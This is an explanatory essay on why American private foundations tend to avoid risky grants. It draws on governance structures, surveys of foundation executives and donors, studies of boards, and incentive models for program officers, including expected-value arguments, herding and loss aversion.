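# Why foundations avoid risky grants, and what lets some funders make them

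## Foundations, who they answer to, and the risks a grant carries

A private foundation is a charity that gets its money from one person, family or company and spends it mostly on grants to other organisations. Unlike a public charity, it generally does not ask the public for donations, according to *Private Foundations* by the Council on Foundations, an American membership body. The United States has about 120,000 private foundations, according to Nonprofit Issues' *IRS exempt organizations reach nearly 2.1 million*. At the end of 2025 they held about $1.87 trillion in financial assets, according to FRED (2026), the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. Most are small. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, reports in *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026) that foundations with $100 million or more filed 1.5% of the returns and held 68.3% of the assets.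 Small family foundations often have no paid staff, and only larger foundations have executives and specialists.

A foundation begins when a donor gives it cash or shares and gets a tax deduction. The donor cannot take the gift back. It becomes the endowment, a pool of investments that the foundation spends part of each year (US law requires most foundations to spend about 5%). A board of trustees is legally responsible for the foundation, though the donor may sit on the board and fill the other seats with relatives and friends. The board appoints a chief executive, usually called the president, who oversees the program officers. Each program officer finds, investigates and recommends grants in one field.

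The Hewlett Foundation, one of the largest in the country, describes how its board, president and staff divide the work in its guiding principles (2021). The board chooses and evaluates the president, approves the overall budget and probes the staff's recommendations, while the president sets the agenda and the staff supply the expertise. The foundation says that anything that might lead the trustees to reject a proposal will normally have been anticipated before it reaches the board. A program officer can therefore drop an idea that the trustees would dislike before any trustee has seen it.

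A grant usually starts with a program officer. At the MacArthur Foundation, whose *Grant Application Process* has four stages, the officer invites an organisation to draft a proposal that fits an existing strategy. The applicant sends a description of the work, with budgets and audited accounts. The officer then writes an analysis for the foundation's leadership, and some proposals also go to the board. Successful applicants sign a grant agreement and then receive the money. At the Brinson Foundation, according to its *Grantseekers* page, only the board can approve a grant, and staff prepare recommendations each spring and autumn. The Erb Family Foundation tells applicants to allow three to five months for a decision, and wants a progress report six months into a new grant and a final report two months after it ends. Practice varies a good deal, as Inside Philanthropy's *How Do Foundations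 Make Grantmaking Decisions?* points out, but the board is ultimately responsible everywhere.

### Who can punish a bad grant

Hardly anyone outside a foundation can hold it to account. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in Boston Review that a foundation has no voters who can remove it, no customers who can leave and no investors to satisfy. Its grantees are badly placed to complain because they hope for more money. Reich quotes the judge Richard Posner, who called the perpetual foundation "answerable to nobody". Alan Fowler, a former foundation program officer, agrees in Alliance magazine that grantees almost never impose a sanction. He adds that public scrutiny comes after the foundation has made the grant, and usually from a distance.

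The law provides some accountability. According to The ALI Adviser, a charitable trust generally has no identifiable beneficiaries who could go to court, so the common-law courts gave that role to the attorney general. Most state attorneys general can pursue directors who breach their duties and can dissolve the organisation, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101*. But an honest grant to a project that fails is not by itself a breach of duty, and Evelyn Brody, a scholar of charity law, found that few attorneys general have the funding and the inclination for aggressive enforcement.

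The IRS can tax unlawful grants and withdraw a foundation's tax exemption. It is hard to tell from the published numbers how closely it is checking. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2026), counted 15% fewer completed examinations of exempt organisations in fiscal 2025 than in 2021. Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) reports a rise of a third between fiscal 2024 and 2025, but only in examinations of the forms that public charities file. Private foundations file a different form.

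The tax agency has recently become more of a threat to foundations for political reasons. In a September 2026 letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026), senators cited press reports that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations. In November, Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of at least four criminal investigations, whose subjects remain unnamed. These dangers are serious for a foundation, but they have little to do with whether its grants succeed.

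*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review by a newcomer to foundation work, argues that the picture of foundations as unaccountable focuses too much on formal accountability. Voters can't remove federal judges either, but judges care about their reputations and worry about legislators, and foundations have less legal protection than courts do. This seems right, but such pressure falls on grants that annoy somebody. A dull grant that achieves nothing will rarely bring a foundation a hostile headline or a hearing in Congress, so informal accountability may itself make foundations cautious.

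People who know the field describe it as cautious. Commentators routinely call foundations society's risk capital, and Inside Philanthropy's *What Is “Risk” in Philanthropy* finds it ironic that the same funders tend to be "allergic to risk". A veteran of Atlantic Philanthropies, a large foundation, wrote in Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations* that few people associate foundations with courageous risk-taking, and blamed boards and senior managers drawn from the establishment. Fowler reports that a meeting on international development reached the same conclusion, with surprise and regret. These are impressions, though they come from insiders with no obvious reason to disparage their own field. If they are accurate, some foundations act as if they expect to be punished, even though they are among the freest institutions in society.

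### Why freedom might make risk their job

Reich starts from the tax breaks for charitable giving, which cost the US Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion in 2011. He asks what a democracy gets in return for subsidizing the preferences of rich people. The answer he prefers in the essay is what he calls the discovery argument. Citizens may agree on an aim, such as better schools, without knowing how to reach it, and because conditions keep changing, they need a steady supply of experiments. Companies are poor at running long, uncertain experiments because they must show quarterly results, and elected officials must show results before the next election. A foundation has neither deadline, and its endowment may last forever, so it can fund an experiment and wait. If the idea works, government or business can adopt it on a scale that no foundation could afford, and if it fails, society has at least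 learned something.

Reich developed the argument in his book *Just Giving* (2018), which uses the phrase "risk capital" to describe what foundations are for. Hilary Pearson, a former head of Canada's association of foundations, highlights the phrase in CSIP Ashoka's review of the book. Reich offers it as a standard to hold foundations to, but he is less hopeful about their actual conduct. According to Pue's summary in *Foundations as Purveyors of Intergenerational Justice?* (2018), Reich thinks foundations underperform on discovery and tend to avoid risk, especially the small ones.

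Holden Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In 2016 he led Open Philanthropy, a funder that drew most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky argued from comparative advantage, the idea that a funder should do what it is better placed to do than other institutions. Philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they do not have to make a profit or win over a wide audience. He concluded that they should look for work that is unproven, slow to pay off or hard to explain, because nobody else can easily fund it. The current version of the argument, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, adds that an idea with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal probably already has funding.

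Karnofsky called the resulting practice hits-based giving, in which the funder expects a few large successes to make up for many failures. It is a form of risk-tolerant grantmaking, which means funding projects that will probably fail but would be valuable enough to justify the risk if they succeeded. Coefficient Giving's historical examples are the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution in crop yields; Katharine McCormick's money for the research behind the contraceptive pill; and the March of Dimes' support for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. *Watchdogging Foundations* complains that foundations cite the same few triumphs whenever they defend themselves and that hardly anyone examines the claims rigorously. Of the three funders, only Rockefeller was an endowed foundation. McCormick was spending her own fortune, and the March of Dimes raised its money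 from the public.

Both arguments show that foundations can take risks, but not why anyone inside one would want to. Coefficient Giving compares its approach with venture capital, in which most of the value comes from a few enormous successes. But a venture capitalist who backs one of those gets rich, while a foundation that backs a vaccine has the same endowment whether the vaccine succeeds or fails. Fowler makes much the same point when he asks why staff with plenty of safer applicants to choose from would take on uncertainty that nobody inside the foundation demands. He thinks foundations end up cautious unless someone in charge pushes them to take risks.

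### Five different risks

The word "risk" covers at least five things that can go wrong with a grant, and the cost of each falls on different people.

The plainest risk is that the grant achieves nothing. A foundation may spend for years on American schools, as the Gates Foundation has, and leave the school system much as it was. Inside Philanthropy observes that such failure poses no real threat to the funder because it still has its endowment, whereas officials can lose elections, businesses can go bankrupt and nonprofits can lose their funding. The people the work should have helped lose the most. The grantee loses the next most, since it may have hired staff and built its reputation around the project and must now find another funder. A foundation with fifty grants of equal size loses a fiftieth of a budget it had to spend anyway.

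A grant can also do harm. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back its own cause, and its staff try to estimate how much damage a project could do if it turned out to be badly misguided. Most of that damage would fall on people who have no say in the foundation and usually no claim against it, such as other groups working for the same policy, or the public. A foundation that counted only its own losses would therefore worry too little about harm.

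Misuse of money is a separate risk from project failure, since a project can fail with every dollar accounted for. Misuse includes both theft and mismanagement. Inside Philanthropy mentions mismanagement as the danger in MacKenzie Scott's large gifts, which recipients can spend as they choose. Audited accounts, grant agreements and progress reports exist largely to prevent misuse. Honest grantees have to spend staff time on these precautions too, and if money does go missing, the grantee's officers are the first to be questioned.

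A grant also carries reputational exposure, the harm it could do to the standing of the funder or donor whether or not it works. Research may embarrass its backers for years before it turns out to be correct. The donor, the trustees and the president feel this embarrassment personally, as they seldom do when a project fails. Fowler doubts that it does the institution lasting damage, because nobody can take away its income. A grantee has less to fall back on, and if the funder retreats from a controversy, the grantee must face it with less money. The grantee stands to lose more than the funder from most of what can go wrong with a grant.

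Breaking the law is the only one of the five risks with a published penalty. A foundation that makes what the tax code calls a taxable expenditure owes a tax of 20% of the amount. Exponent Philanthropy's *Six Excise Taxes Every Private Foundation Needs to Know* includes spending on lobbying, electioneering and non-charitable purposes in this category. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment owes 5%, up to $10,000. On an unlawful grant of $1 million, the foundation would owe $200,000 and the manager $10,000, and the foundation would owe a further $1 million if it failed to correct the breach in time. The IRS exempts a manager who acted on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion, so managers have a personal reason to consult lawyers early.

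Critics who call foundations timid mostly mean that foundations will not fund projects likely to achieve nothing. Much of the procedure a grant goes through guards against other risks, such as misuse, embarrassment and illegality. A foundation could, at least in principle, tolerate more failure and still keep all of that procedure.

### What it means to be risk-averse

Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of hits-based giving contained an example that makes the charge of timidity precise. It compares two grants of $1 million each. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A grant's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the risky grant this is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, the same as for the safe one. A funder who cares only about expected value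 will be indifferent between the two.

A risk-averse funder prefers preventing 500 deaths for certain to a gamble with the same expected value. The more averse the funder is, the more the gamble has to offer before the funder will accept it. A funder who requires at least a 10% chance of preventing 8,000 deaths will turn down gambles that would prevent nearly 800 deaths on average and choose the certain 500 instead.

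A foundation that makes fifty such gambles, each independent of the others, can expect about five successes and 25,000 deaths prevented, with about a 0.5% chance that all fifty fail. But a program officer who has staked a year's work on one of them faces a 90% chance of having nothing to show for it, as does the grantee.

The 10% is an estimate that somebody at the foundation has to make, often with few comparable cases to go on. If the true chance is 5%, the gamble prevents 250 deaths on average, and a funder who prefers the certain 500 is choosing the grant that prevents more deaths. Refusing the long shot therefore counts as caution only if the estimates deserve trust. Coefficient Giving, which still uses the example, now warns that its staff suspect their models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. Since failed bets also have real downsides, they accept this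 as a practical reason to favour safer grants, even where a riskier one looks better on paper. Such a bias is to be expected, because a funder who picks the most promising of several hundred proposals will pick a disproportionate number whose promise somebody has overestimated. An outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the trustees disliked the risk or doubted the estimate, and the law does not require a foundation to publish its reasoning.

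## How cautious foundations are

Much of the evidence that foundations are cautious comes from surveys of the people who run them. One of the largest is *How Far Have We Come?* (2013), by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a Massachusetts nonprofit that studies foundations and gets some of its money from them. The center sent a questionnaire to 472 chief executives of American foundations that give away at least $5 million a year. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Government Gridlock and Spending Cuts Prevent Social Progress, Say Grant Makers*, 211 answered.

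The center asked them in an open-ended question what worried them about the future of foundations. Ellie Buteau (2014) reports in *Data Point* that 16%, or about 34 people, mentioned an unwillingness to take risks or to adapt. It was one of the three most common worries, along with government interference (16%) and the economy (15%).

Insiders describe caution as the field's main fault, yet only 16 percent of executives raised it, perhaps because the question was open-ended. An executive who would readily have agreed that foundations avoid risk, but was thinking about Congress at the time, counts as not having raised it. The category also combines two complaints, that foundations avoid risk and that they resist change. A foundation can keep its old priorities and still take gambles, or change its priorities every three years and pick safe projects each time.

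In the center's next big survey, *The Future of Foundation Philanthropy*, Buteau, Orensten and Loh (2016) collected answers from 167 chief executives of the country's largest foundations and interviewed 41 more. Almost two-thirds of those surveyed named something inside their own foundation as one of the main barriers to its goals. These internal barriers include having too many goals, trouble with hiring and confusion over who decides what, so the figure doesn't show how many executives thought their foundation was too cautious. Some did complain of caution, including one who described a "lack of bravery in grantmaking", but the researchers don't say how many.

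Executives also judge foundations in general more harshly than their own. In 2013 most thought their own foundation was already doing what works best. In 2016, 42% considered foundations overall poorly prepared for coming changes in society, but only 15% said the same of their own. Both judgments could be right, because these executives run the largest foundations and may have been thinking of the many thousands of smaller ones. More likely, they notice other people's faults more easily than their own. They may also be reluctant to disclose their own foundations' failures. In 2018, 37% of 119 chief executives admitted to hesitating before sharing them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018).

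Judy Belk's account is only one person's, but she had worked at both a corporate foundation and a private one. She ran the Levi Strauss Foundation, the charitable arm of the jeans company, before spending a year at a large private foundation around 2000. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *CEO Reflections on the Future of Foundation Philanthropy* (2016), she recalls that the private foundation felt more corporate than the corporation. People there had plenty of good ideas but were cautious and in less of a hurry to act on them. She left convinced that at a large foundation she would have to conform or be in charge. In 2014 she became head of another foundation, the California Wellness Foundation, and found some of the same habits there.

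### What wealthy donors say about risk

Sargeant and Shang report in *Risk Perception and Management in Development Philanthropy* that 2.3% of wealthy donors want to take substantial risks with their philanthropic assets, and they treat this as evidence that many philanthropists avoid risk in their giving. The figure comes from the 2012 edition of a study that Bank of America runs with Indiana University. The study sampled 700 households with at least $1 million besides their home or an income of at least $200,000, according to My Sweet Charity's *Bank of America Study Provides Interesting Philanthropy Insight* (2013). If all of them answered the question, 2.3% is about 16 households.

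The 2010 edition gives a less dramatic picture. PLANADVISER's *Wealthy Still Giving, but Less* reports that 23% of households would accept above-average or substantial risk with their philanthropic investments, against 35% with their personal ones. It also reports that 26% would take no risk with their philanthropic investments, against 10% with their personal ones. The share of donors willing to take such risks is unlikely to have fallen from 23% to 2.3% in two years. The 2.3% probably counts only those who would accept substantial risk, while the 23% also includes those who would accept above-average risk. The 2010 sample may also have been atypical, since ThinkAdvisor's *BofA Merrill Lynch Issues High-Net-Worth Philanthropy Study* (2010) reports that just over 800 of the 20,000 households contacted responded, or about 4%.

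A more serious problem is that the question seems to have been about investing, not grants. The bank's Claire Costello explained the 2010 result by saying that people think philanthropic capital should be invested with suitable care because it is meant for the public benefit. Sargeant and Shang note that the study dealt only with financial risk. A donor who keeps a charitable fund in government bonds may still give all of it to a project that is unlikely to succeed. The donor might have good reason to hold bonds, since a stock market crash would leave less money for the project.

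Most respondents probably had no such fund. In the 2014 edition, U.S. Trust (2014), the bank's wealth-management arm, found that 6% of wealthy households had a private foundation and 14.5% had a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. For 82.5%, most giving came directly from their own assets and income. If the earlier samples were similar, the question about philanthropic assets was hypothetical for most respondents. The 2.3% figure is therefore very weak evidence about donors' willingness to make risky grants, and even weaker evidence about foundations' willingness to do so.

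For their own research on giving, Sargeant and Shang interviewed twenty people who had each put more than $5 million into international development. These donors worried most about failing to help the people they meant to help. Embarrassment and lost money mattered mainly when they made that failure more likely. However, the study's funders had recommended the first participants for their skill in managing risk, and the interviewers asked everyone to recall a risky decision. The interviews are therefore evidence of how bold donors think, but they can't be used to estimate how common such donors are.

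### Whether funders ask about risk at all

*Foundations Don't Know What They're Risking* (Winkelstein and Whelpton, 2017) describes a telephone survey of 200 funders and 200 nonprofits that the Open Road Alliance, which Winkelstein directs, commissioned in 2015. Of the funders, 76% did not ask applicants what might go wrong with a project. The nonprofits said that 87% of the applications they filled in did not ask for an assessment of risk.

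Both groups nevertheless estimated that about one project in five meets an unforeseen problem and needs extra money to finish on time and in full. More than 60% of funders said they could respond to requests for extra money, and most requests succeeded, but only 17% of funders set money aside in advance. Only 60% of grantees felt comfortable discussing what might go wrong before an award, and even fewer, 52%, felt comfortable doing so afterward.

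Winkelstein and Whelpton also asked more than 100 foundations and nonprofits for their written policies on risk. Fifteen replied, sending 19 documents. Ten dealt only with financial risk, five only with the risk that the work would not have its intended effect, and four with both. Those who replied may be unusual, and the others may have had policies they chose not to share. Still, the documents fit the pattern of precautions against misuse and embarrassment described earlier. St. David's Foundation in Austin, for example, scores applicants on their audited accounts, the competence of their board and whether they have other funders, but not on the risks of the project itself. A new organisation with an excellent idea would probably score badly on all three.

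None of this clearly shows that funders are risk-averse. A funder afraid of failure would surely want to know what could go wrong, so failing to ask looks more like carelessness. But a foundation that only supports familiar organisations doing familiar things may see no need to ask. Winkelstein and Whelpton do not think that philanthropists consciously avoid risk. They complain that funders talk about taking risks but lack the means to do it well. A review of the field's literature that Open Road commissioned in 2016 found 72 publications on risk, 26 of them about funders' willingness to take it, but no public dataset measuring that willingness.

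More recent interviews confirm that foundations think about grants going wrong. For *Risks in Grantmaking*, Archibald, Tajaddini and Dunkley (2023) interviewed 34 directors and grant staff at Australian foundations and sorted their worries into eleven types. One major worry was that a grantee would manage or carry out the work badly, but staff were also unsure of their own assessments and of what happened inside their foundation. A foundation may still take a risk that worries it a great deal.

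### Boards that stay where they are

*Fear, Tradition, and Serendipity* (Millesen and Martin, 2018) is the closest study of foundations' actual decisions. It covers community foundations, which raise money from many donors in one area and make grants there, and so are legally public charities. Millesen and Martin began with self-assessments from the boards of 45 community foundations. They then observed 15 more closely and interviewed the chief executive and at least five board members at each.

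They found a lot of planning and very little change. Boards mostly justified their decisions afterwards, on the cautious grounds that they would do some good locally. One foundation's board spent six to eight months discussing whether to take a lead on planning for local growth, which would have involved transport, air quality and development. It dropped the idea because people might think the foundation was for or against growth, and donors might stay away. Another board had argued for years over whether to keep making many small grants or put substantial money into one or two problems.

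This study is better evidence of behaviour than any of the surveys because the researchers could compare what board members wanted with what they did. They do not count how many decisions were cautious, though, and some of the inertia came from not knowing how to do something new rather than from disliking risk. The larger problem is that community foundations have donors who can leave. Fear of losing donors can hardly apply to a private foundation that already has its endowment, so the study doesn't explain why such a foundation would be timid, although Millesen and Martin believe their findings apply to nonprofits of every kind. This difference also affects how to read the center's 2016 survey, in which 26% of the foundations were community foundations.

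### Foundations that accept risk

Some private foundations are more willing to take risks. In Nonprofit Quarterly, a researcher who had worked in private foundations for twenty years described 51 interviews with trustees, staff and grantees connected with 33 of them. These foundations were flexible with certain grantees whose missions closely matched their own, made them commitments over several years and expected them to experiment. One founder said, "If you don't have failed grants, you're not taking enough risk." Entrepreneurs had started many of the foundations, and the researcher thinks they brought an investor's habits with them.

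In one case, a rural child-welfare agency had nowhere to house homeless children who were waiting for foster care. It had neither the money to buy a building nor the experience to renovate one. A local foundation that already knew the agency decided that its plan was too small, enlarged it, put up the first money, found the building and managed the work. Many funders would have turned the agency down. But a shelter for homeless children was unlikely to fail. The risk was mostly in the agency's lack of experience, and the foundation removed much of it by doing the difficult parts itself.

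The researcher looked for experienced foundations through their associations, and the foundations chose grantees for interview with whom they thought they had a good partnership. The 33 therefore don't show how common such foundations are. The grantees called this treatment rare, and the researcher accepts that foundations are often justly accused of risk aversion. The study does show that being a private foundation isn't enough to make a funder timid. It also suggests that the same foundation can be adventurous with one grantee and conventional with another.

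### What grant records can show

A record of where foundations' money went is better evidence of their caution than their attitudes are. American private foundations list their grants, with recipients and amounts, on public tax returns, so an analyst can count how much goes to the same organisations each year and how much goes to new ones. Winkelstein and Whelpton hoped to find more direct evidence, and Open Road approached foundations and the main data centres before turning to a survey. But foundations do not routinely record the risks they face, and the returns do not show which grants went to rescue a project in trouble. Researchers can therefore only infer caution from the returns.

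In both the 2010 and 2014 editions of the Bank of America study, 66% of wealthy households said they gave partly because they support the same causes or organisations every year. But My Sweet Charity reports that 30% of wealthy donors stopped giving to at least one organisation in 2011. The most common reason for stopping in the 2010 edition was that the charity had asked too often or for too much, and PLANADVISER does not list disappointing results among the main reasons. These are individuals' accounts of their own giving, and a foundation with professional staff may behave differently.

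Even an exact count of repeated grants would be hard to interpret. A program officer who has watched an organisation for ten years knows things about it that no application contains, and may renew its grant for that reason. Repeated grants can also make a risky one possible. Many of the grantees in the Nonprofit Quarterly study started as ordinary recipients, and the foundation began to take chances on them only once it knew them. A tax return would not show whether a foundation kept renewing a grant out of habit or as part of such a partnership. An analyst would have to find out whether the work had changed, for instance whether the tenth grant paid for an experiment or for the same after-school club as the first.

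Whether a grant goes to a new organisation is an imperfect sign of how risky it is. A new organisation has no track record, so it is more likely to be mismanaged, but its work may be thoroughly proven, such as opening a food bank in a town without one. A grant to a famous university could pay for research that will almost certainly fail. "New" on a tax return may also mean only that this foundation has not funded the organisation before.

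The share of a funder's money that is unrestricted, meaning that grantees can spend it as they choose, shows how far the funder trusts them. It is also partly related to risk. In Open Road's survey, 44% of nonprofits covered unexpected costs from their own operating or unrestricted funds, so a funder that pays only for projects leaves more of the risk with the grantee. Multi-year grants help too, by giving slow work time to show results. Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, wrote in *CEO Reflections* that foundations should stop pressing grantees for measurable results within two or three years. But a foundation could score very well on both measures by making only ten-year unrestricted grants to well-run opera houses, which are about as safe as grants can be.

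### How much risk would be right

The field has not agreed on how cautious foundations should be, so critics have no shared standard for calling them too cautious. The founder of Open Road and the president of the Rockefeller Foundation argue in Stanford Social Innovation Review that being risk-averse is not objectively better or worse than taking risks. They think each board should decide how much risk it wants and then tell its staff and applicants.

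People disagree about which projects are risky. Sargeant and Shang's donors tended to call a project high-risk when its results were hard to measure, slow to appear or open to dispute. One donor began by distributing pain relief to dying children, and she could count the children she reached. She came to think that the real obstacle was the country's doctors, who regarded palliative care as an admission of failure, so she set out to change how they trained. She no longer knew what to count. Her second project may well have been more likely to fail, but the difference she could see was that it was less legible. A legible project is one whose merit an outsider can check quickly from credentials, evidence or measurable outputs. A foundation that insists on legible projects will look risk-averse, and may think of itself that way, even if it has never compared projects' chances of success.

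A riskier grant is not always a better one. Winkelstein and Whelpton imagine two housing programmes for homeless young people, identical except that one takes people with serious addictions. An investor who accepts a greater chance of loss expects a larger return if things go well, but here the riskier programme would probably house fewer people for the same money. A funder might still prefer it, believing that housing someone with an addiction is worth more because it is harder, but choosing the other programme would not necessarily be timid.

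Comparing expected values, as in the earlier example of the two grants, avoids this difficulty, but an outsider can do it only by knowing which proposals the foundation rejected and what chance of success each had. Failure rates could also indicate caution, since a foundation that made only one-in-ten gambles should see about nine in ten of them fail. The rate in Open Road's survey is far lower, at one project in five, but it counts only projects that needed more money because of an unforeseen event. It leaves out projects that finished on time and within budget but changed nothing.

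Comparing funders with similar aims is more promising, because we can see that one takes more risk than another without knowing how much risk is right. Grantees in the Nonprofit Quarterly study said that foundations with more than about $500 million, or with offices far from the work, were less willing to experiment. Belk found a private foundation, which had no shareholders to answer to, more cautious than the charitable arm of a company.

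## Staff incentives and what a living donor changes

A foundation can be more cautious than anyone who works there would like. Suppose the trustees and president sincerely want bold grants, and a program officer has found one. The officer still has to decide whether to recommend it, and the officer's stakes differ from the foundation's. If the project fails visibly, the officer suffers a loss f, such as lower standing with colleagues or a missed promotion. If it succeeds, the officer receives a gain s, in credit and satisfaction. With a probability of success p, the officer comes out ahead on average only if p × s > (1 − p) × f, or p > f/(f + s).

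If failure and success matter equally to an officer, a project needs at least a 50% chance of success for the officer to back it. If a failure hurts the officer three times as much as a success helps (f = 3s), the minimum is 3s/(3s + s), or 75%. For an officer to back a project with a 10% chance of success, s has to be at least nine times f. Few foundations could offer that much credit for a success, since an officer who finds the next vaccine gets the same salary as before.

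The formula doesn't include how much good the project would do. If the grant in the earlier example had a 10% chance of preventing 50,000 deaths instead of 5,000, it would be worth ten times as much as the safe alternative. But the officer's bar would fall only if the credit for success also grew. It would probably grow somewhat, but not tenfold.

Making fifty such grants spreads the risk for the foundation, but not for the officers who propose them. If fifty officers each propose one, and a failure harms an officer three times as much as a success helps, the expected five successes and 45 failures will do the officers 27 times as much harm as good in total. Officers who foresee this will not propose the grants, and trustees, who never see these ideas, may conclude that the field has few bold ones.

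One remedy is to judge each officer on a batch of grants. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, ten grants give a 65% chance of at least one success, which is still below a 75% bar, and twenty give an 88% chance. An officer who makes a handful of large grants a year might need several years to reach twenty.

Nobody has measured f or s, and the model leaves a lot out. Many officers took the job because they care about the cause, which raises s. But PhilanthropyWorx's *Philanthropic Risk*, an essay addressed to grantmakers, describes foundation jobs as scarce, well paid and too pleasant to jeopardise. It says staff learn to greet unproven ideas with guarded interest, because enthusiasm can itself look risky. If f includes even a small chance of losing such a job, it could easily outweigh the credit for a success.

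### Successes that come after the officer has left

Program officers do not stay in the job long. In the Council on Foundations' *2022 Grantmaker Salary and Benefits Report*, which covers 1,003 grantmakers, they had held the job for a median of three years, or four at private foundations, and only 9% had held it for ten years or more. The average was also three years in the 2001 edition, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. These figures count years served so far, not completed terms, and some officers leave the job because they are promoted. Senior program officers had been at their foundations for a median of six years.

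Suppose a project would take ten years to succeed. Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, puts turnover among grantmakers' professional staff at 11.3% in 2025. If an officer has that chance of leaving every year, the chance of staying all ten years is about 30%. An officer who gets no credit after leaving should therefore count a success as worth only 0.3s. If f is three times s, the minimum chance of success the officer would require rises from 75% to 91%.

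That calculation assumes a failure would show while the officer was still there. If failures also took ten years to appear, the officer would discount both outcomes equally and the bar would stay at 75%. But failures often do show first, because a missed milestone appears in the next progress report, while a slow success may show few results for years.

The Hewlett Foundation limits each program officer and director to one eight-year term, and its job notice *Program Officer Performing Arts* (2026) shows that the rule still applies. New officers make few grant decisions in their first six months. Every grant must fit an explicit strategy, and the foundation refreshes its strategies every four to five years, according to a departing director's article in Philanthropy Daily. An officer who backs a ten-year project early in the term will leave before it ends, and the strategy that justified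 it will probably have changed.

The director defends the term limit partly by arguing that staff who expect to seek grants again will treat applicants well. That expectation could also make officers wary of a conspicuous failure that future funders might remember. But an officer in the final year has little to fear from the current employer, so term limits could make officers either more or less willing to take risks.

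### Failing in company

Officers may also care who else made the same mistake. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who invest one after another and want the labour market to think them able. Being wrong alone hurts a manager's reputation more than being wrong with others, because a mistake that able managers also made looks like bad luck. Managers may therefore copy earlier decisions even when their private information favours a different choice, which is sensible for them but wasteful for society. Scharfstein and Stein thought that this herding required able managers to receive similar information, but a comment on the paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the model produces herding without that assumption in all but degenerate cases.

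The reasoning also applies to a program officer who expects to look for another job in a small field, though neither paper is about foundations. Suppose that failing with a famous university, alongside two other large foundations, would hurt the officer's job prospects as much as success would help them. The officer then benefits from recommending the grant only if its chance of success is above 50%. If failing alone with an unknown group would do three times as much harm, that grant needs a chance above 75%. The officer will therefore recommend the university's project at 60% and turn down the unknown group's at 70%, even though the university's is more likely to fail.

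Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out what contract best encourages an employee to try new methods. Paying for immediate results discourages experimentation because the familiar method is the surest way to earn the bonus. The best contract tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. It also gives the employee job security and prompt feedback.

In a laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso, people ran simulated lemonade stands under different contracts. Those whose contract excused early failure ended with the best location 80% of the time, compared with 60% for those on a fixed wage and 40% for those on pay for performance, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*. A program officer's salary is closest to the fixed wage, which in this experiment did better than pay for performance but worse than the contract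 that excused early failure.

Foundations can copy only part of the best incentive scheme. Manso recommends slow-vesting stock options for company managers, and a foundation has no stock. It has more control over f, the penalty for failure, than over s, the credit for success, because it can promise that no one will lose a job over an honest failure. If f fell to a ninth of s, an officer would need only ordinary credit to back the project with a 10% chance of success. But the lemonade sellers soon learned how each location performed, while a foundation may wait years to learn whether a grant worked. Even then it may be unable to tell whether a grant failed because it was bold or because the officer was careless, and an officer who loses nothing by failing has less reason to take care.

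In *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), Holden Karnofsky observed that when a donor or board judges every project, program officers often recommend the grants "they think they can easily justify" instead of the ones they think best. Officers know far more about the field than the people they have to convince, and the knowledge that makes an odd project look promising may be the hardest to pass on. They therefore have good reason to propose projects that are easy to explain, even if nobody has told them to avoid risk.

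Open Philanthropy experimented with a rule to limit this. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, who approved its grants at the time, wanted to understand and feel excited about at least 50% of an officer's portfolio. They needed only to see how someone with more context might be excited about another 40%. They would defer entirely to the officer on the last 10%, provided the possible harm was manageable.

### Loss aversion among foundation staff

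Officers might also be cautious by temperament if they are loss-averse, meaning that they mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. The main study of loss aversion inside a foundation is *Applications of Behavioral Economics in Philanthrophy* (Ettinger and Ettinger, 2015). John R. Ettinger was chief executive of the Helmsley Charitable Trust, a large American foundation. He and John T. Ettinger asked 73 employees of a major foundation 18 hypothetical questions. The foundation was probably his own, since the form asks which "Trust department" people work in.

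Respondents said whether they would make a $1 million grant at various odds of success. At a 70% chance, 90% would make it, compared with 80% at a 60% chance, 53% at 50%, 30% at 40% and 11% at 30%. If these answers reflect personal bars of the f/(f + s) kind, the typical bar was about 50% and only one person in ten had a bar above 70%, so the 75% bar used above would be unusual in this group. Still, almost nine in ten would refuse a grant with a 30% chance of success, and hits-based giving requires accepting much longer odds. Some respondents may have been thinking about value for money rather than how failure would feel.

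The staff were less cautious with the foundation's money than with their own. Sixty of 72 chose a certain $500 over a coin toss for $1,000, and the group as a whole valued the toss at about $350. Most also chose to help 500 households for certain rather than toss a coin to help 1,000, but the group valued that toss at about 460 households, much closer to its expected value of 500. Ettinger and Ettinger cite other research in which people took more risks on behalf of others than for themselves.

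Respondents also compared the regret two imaginary officers would feel. One dropped a grantee that went on to succeed and switched to one that failed. The other stayed with a grantee that failed and passed over one that succeeded. The results were equally bad, but respondents expected, by two to one, that the officer who switched would feel worse. Officers can therefore spare themselves regret by keeping their current grantees. Their superiors will rarely notice the missed opportunities, because grant reports don't mention them.

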